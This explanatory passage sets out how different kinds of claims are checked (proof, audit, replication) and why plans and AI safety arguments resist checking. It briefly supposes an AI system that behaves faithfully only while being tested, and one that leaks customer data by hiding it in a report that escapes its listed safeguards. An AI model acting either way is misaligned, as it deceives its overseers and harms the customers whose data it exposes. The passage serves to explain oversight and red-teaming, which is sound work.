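| A theorem, or a precise property of a program | Proof, with the statement fixed in advance | Whether the statement is the right one |
| Many separate decisions of similar importance | Audit of a random sample | Rare mistakes that do great damage |
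| The result of an experiment or a safety test | Replication, with the test fixed in advance | What the result means |
| A conclusion drawn from several results | Replication of the results, and experts to judge the reasoning | Mistakes that the experts also make |
| A plan | None before someone tries it | Whether it will work |
| An argument that an AI system is safe | None for the whole argument | Dangers that nobody has listed |

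A plan is difficult to check because its main claim is about something that hasn't happened yet. Auditors can check the budget figures, and a program can confirm that the schedule has no conflicts, but a plan that passes both checks can still be bad. If the plan's effects can be undone, people can test it on a small scale. For example, a retailer could let an AI system reorganise one warehouse before the other forty. Such a test doesn't work for a plan that can only be carried out once, or one that a system might follow faithfully only during the test.

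An argument that a system is safe usually combines several kinds of claim. Suppose a developer argues that its AI system cannot leak customers' data. The developer might claim that the program blocking the system's internet access has no gaps, which a formal proof could support. It might also claim that employees followed the rules, which auditors could check by examining a sample of access records. Finally, it might report that the system refused 10,000 requests for private data, and an outside team could repeat that test with new requests.

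Even if all three checks pass, the system could still leak data, for example by hiding it in a report that an employee emails to someone else. The argument assumes that the developer has thought of every route, and no proof, audit or replication of the listed parts can establish that. The developer could pay an outside team to look for missing routes, with a large bonus for each one it finds. Finding none is useful evidence only if the team is about as good at finding such routes as the system itself.
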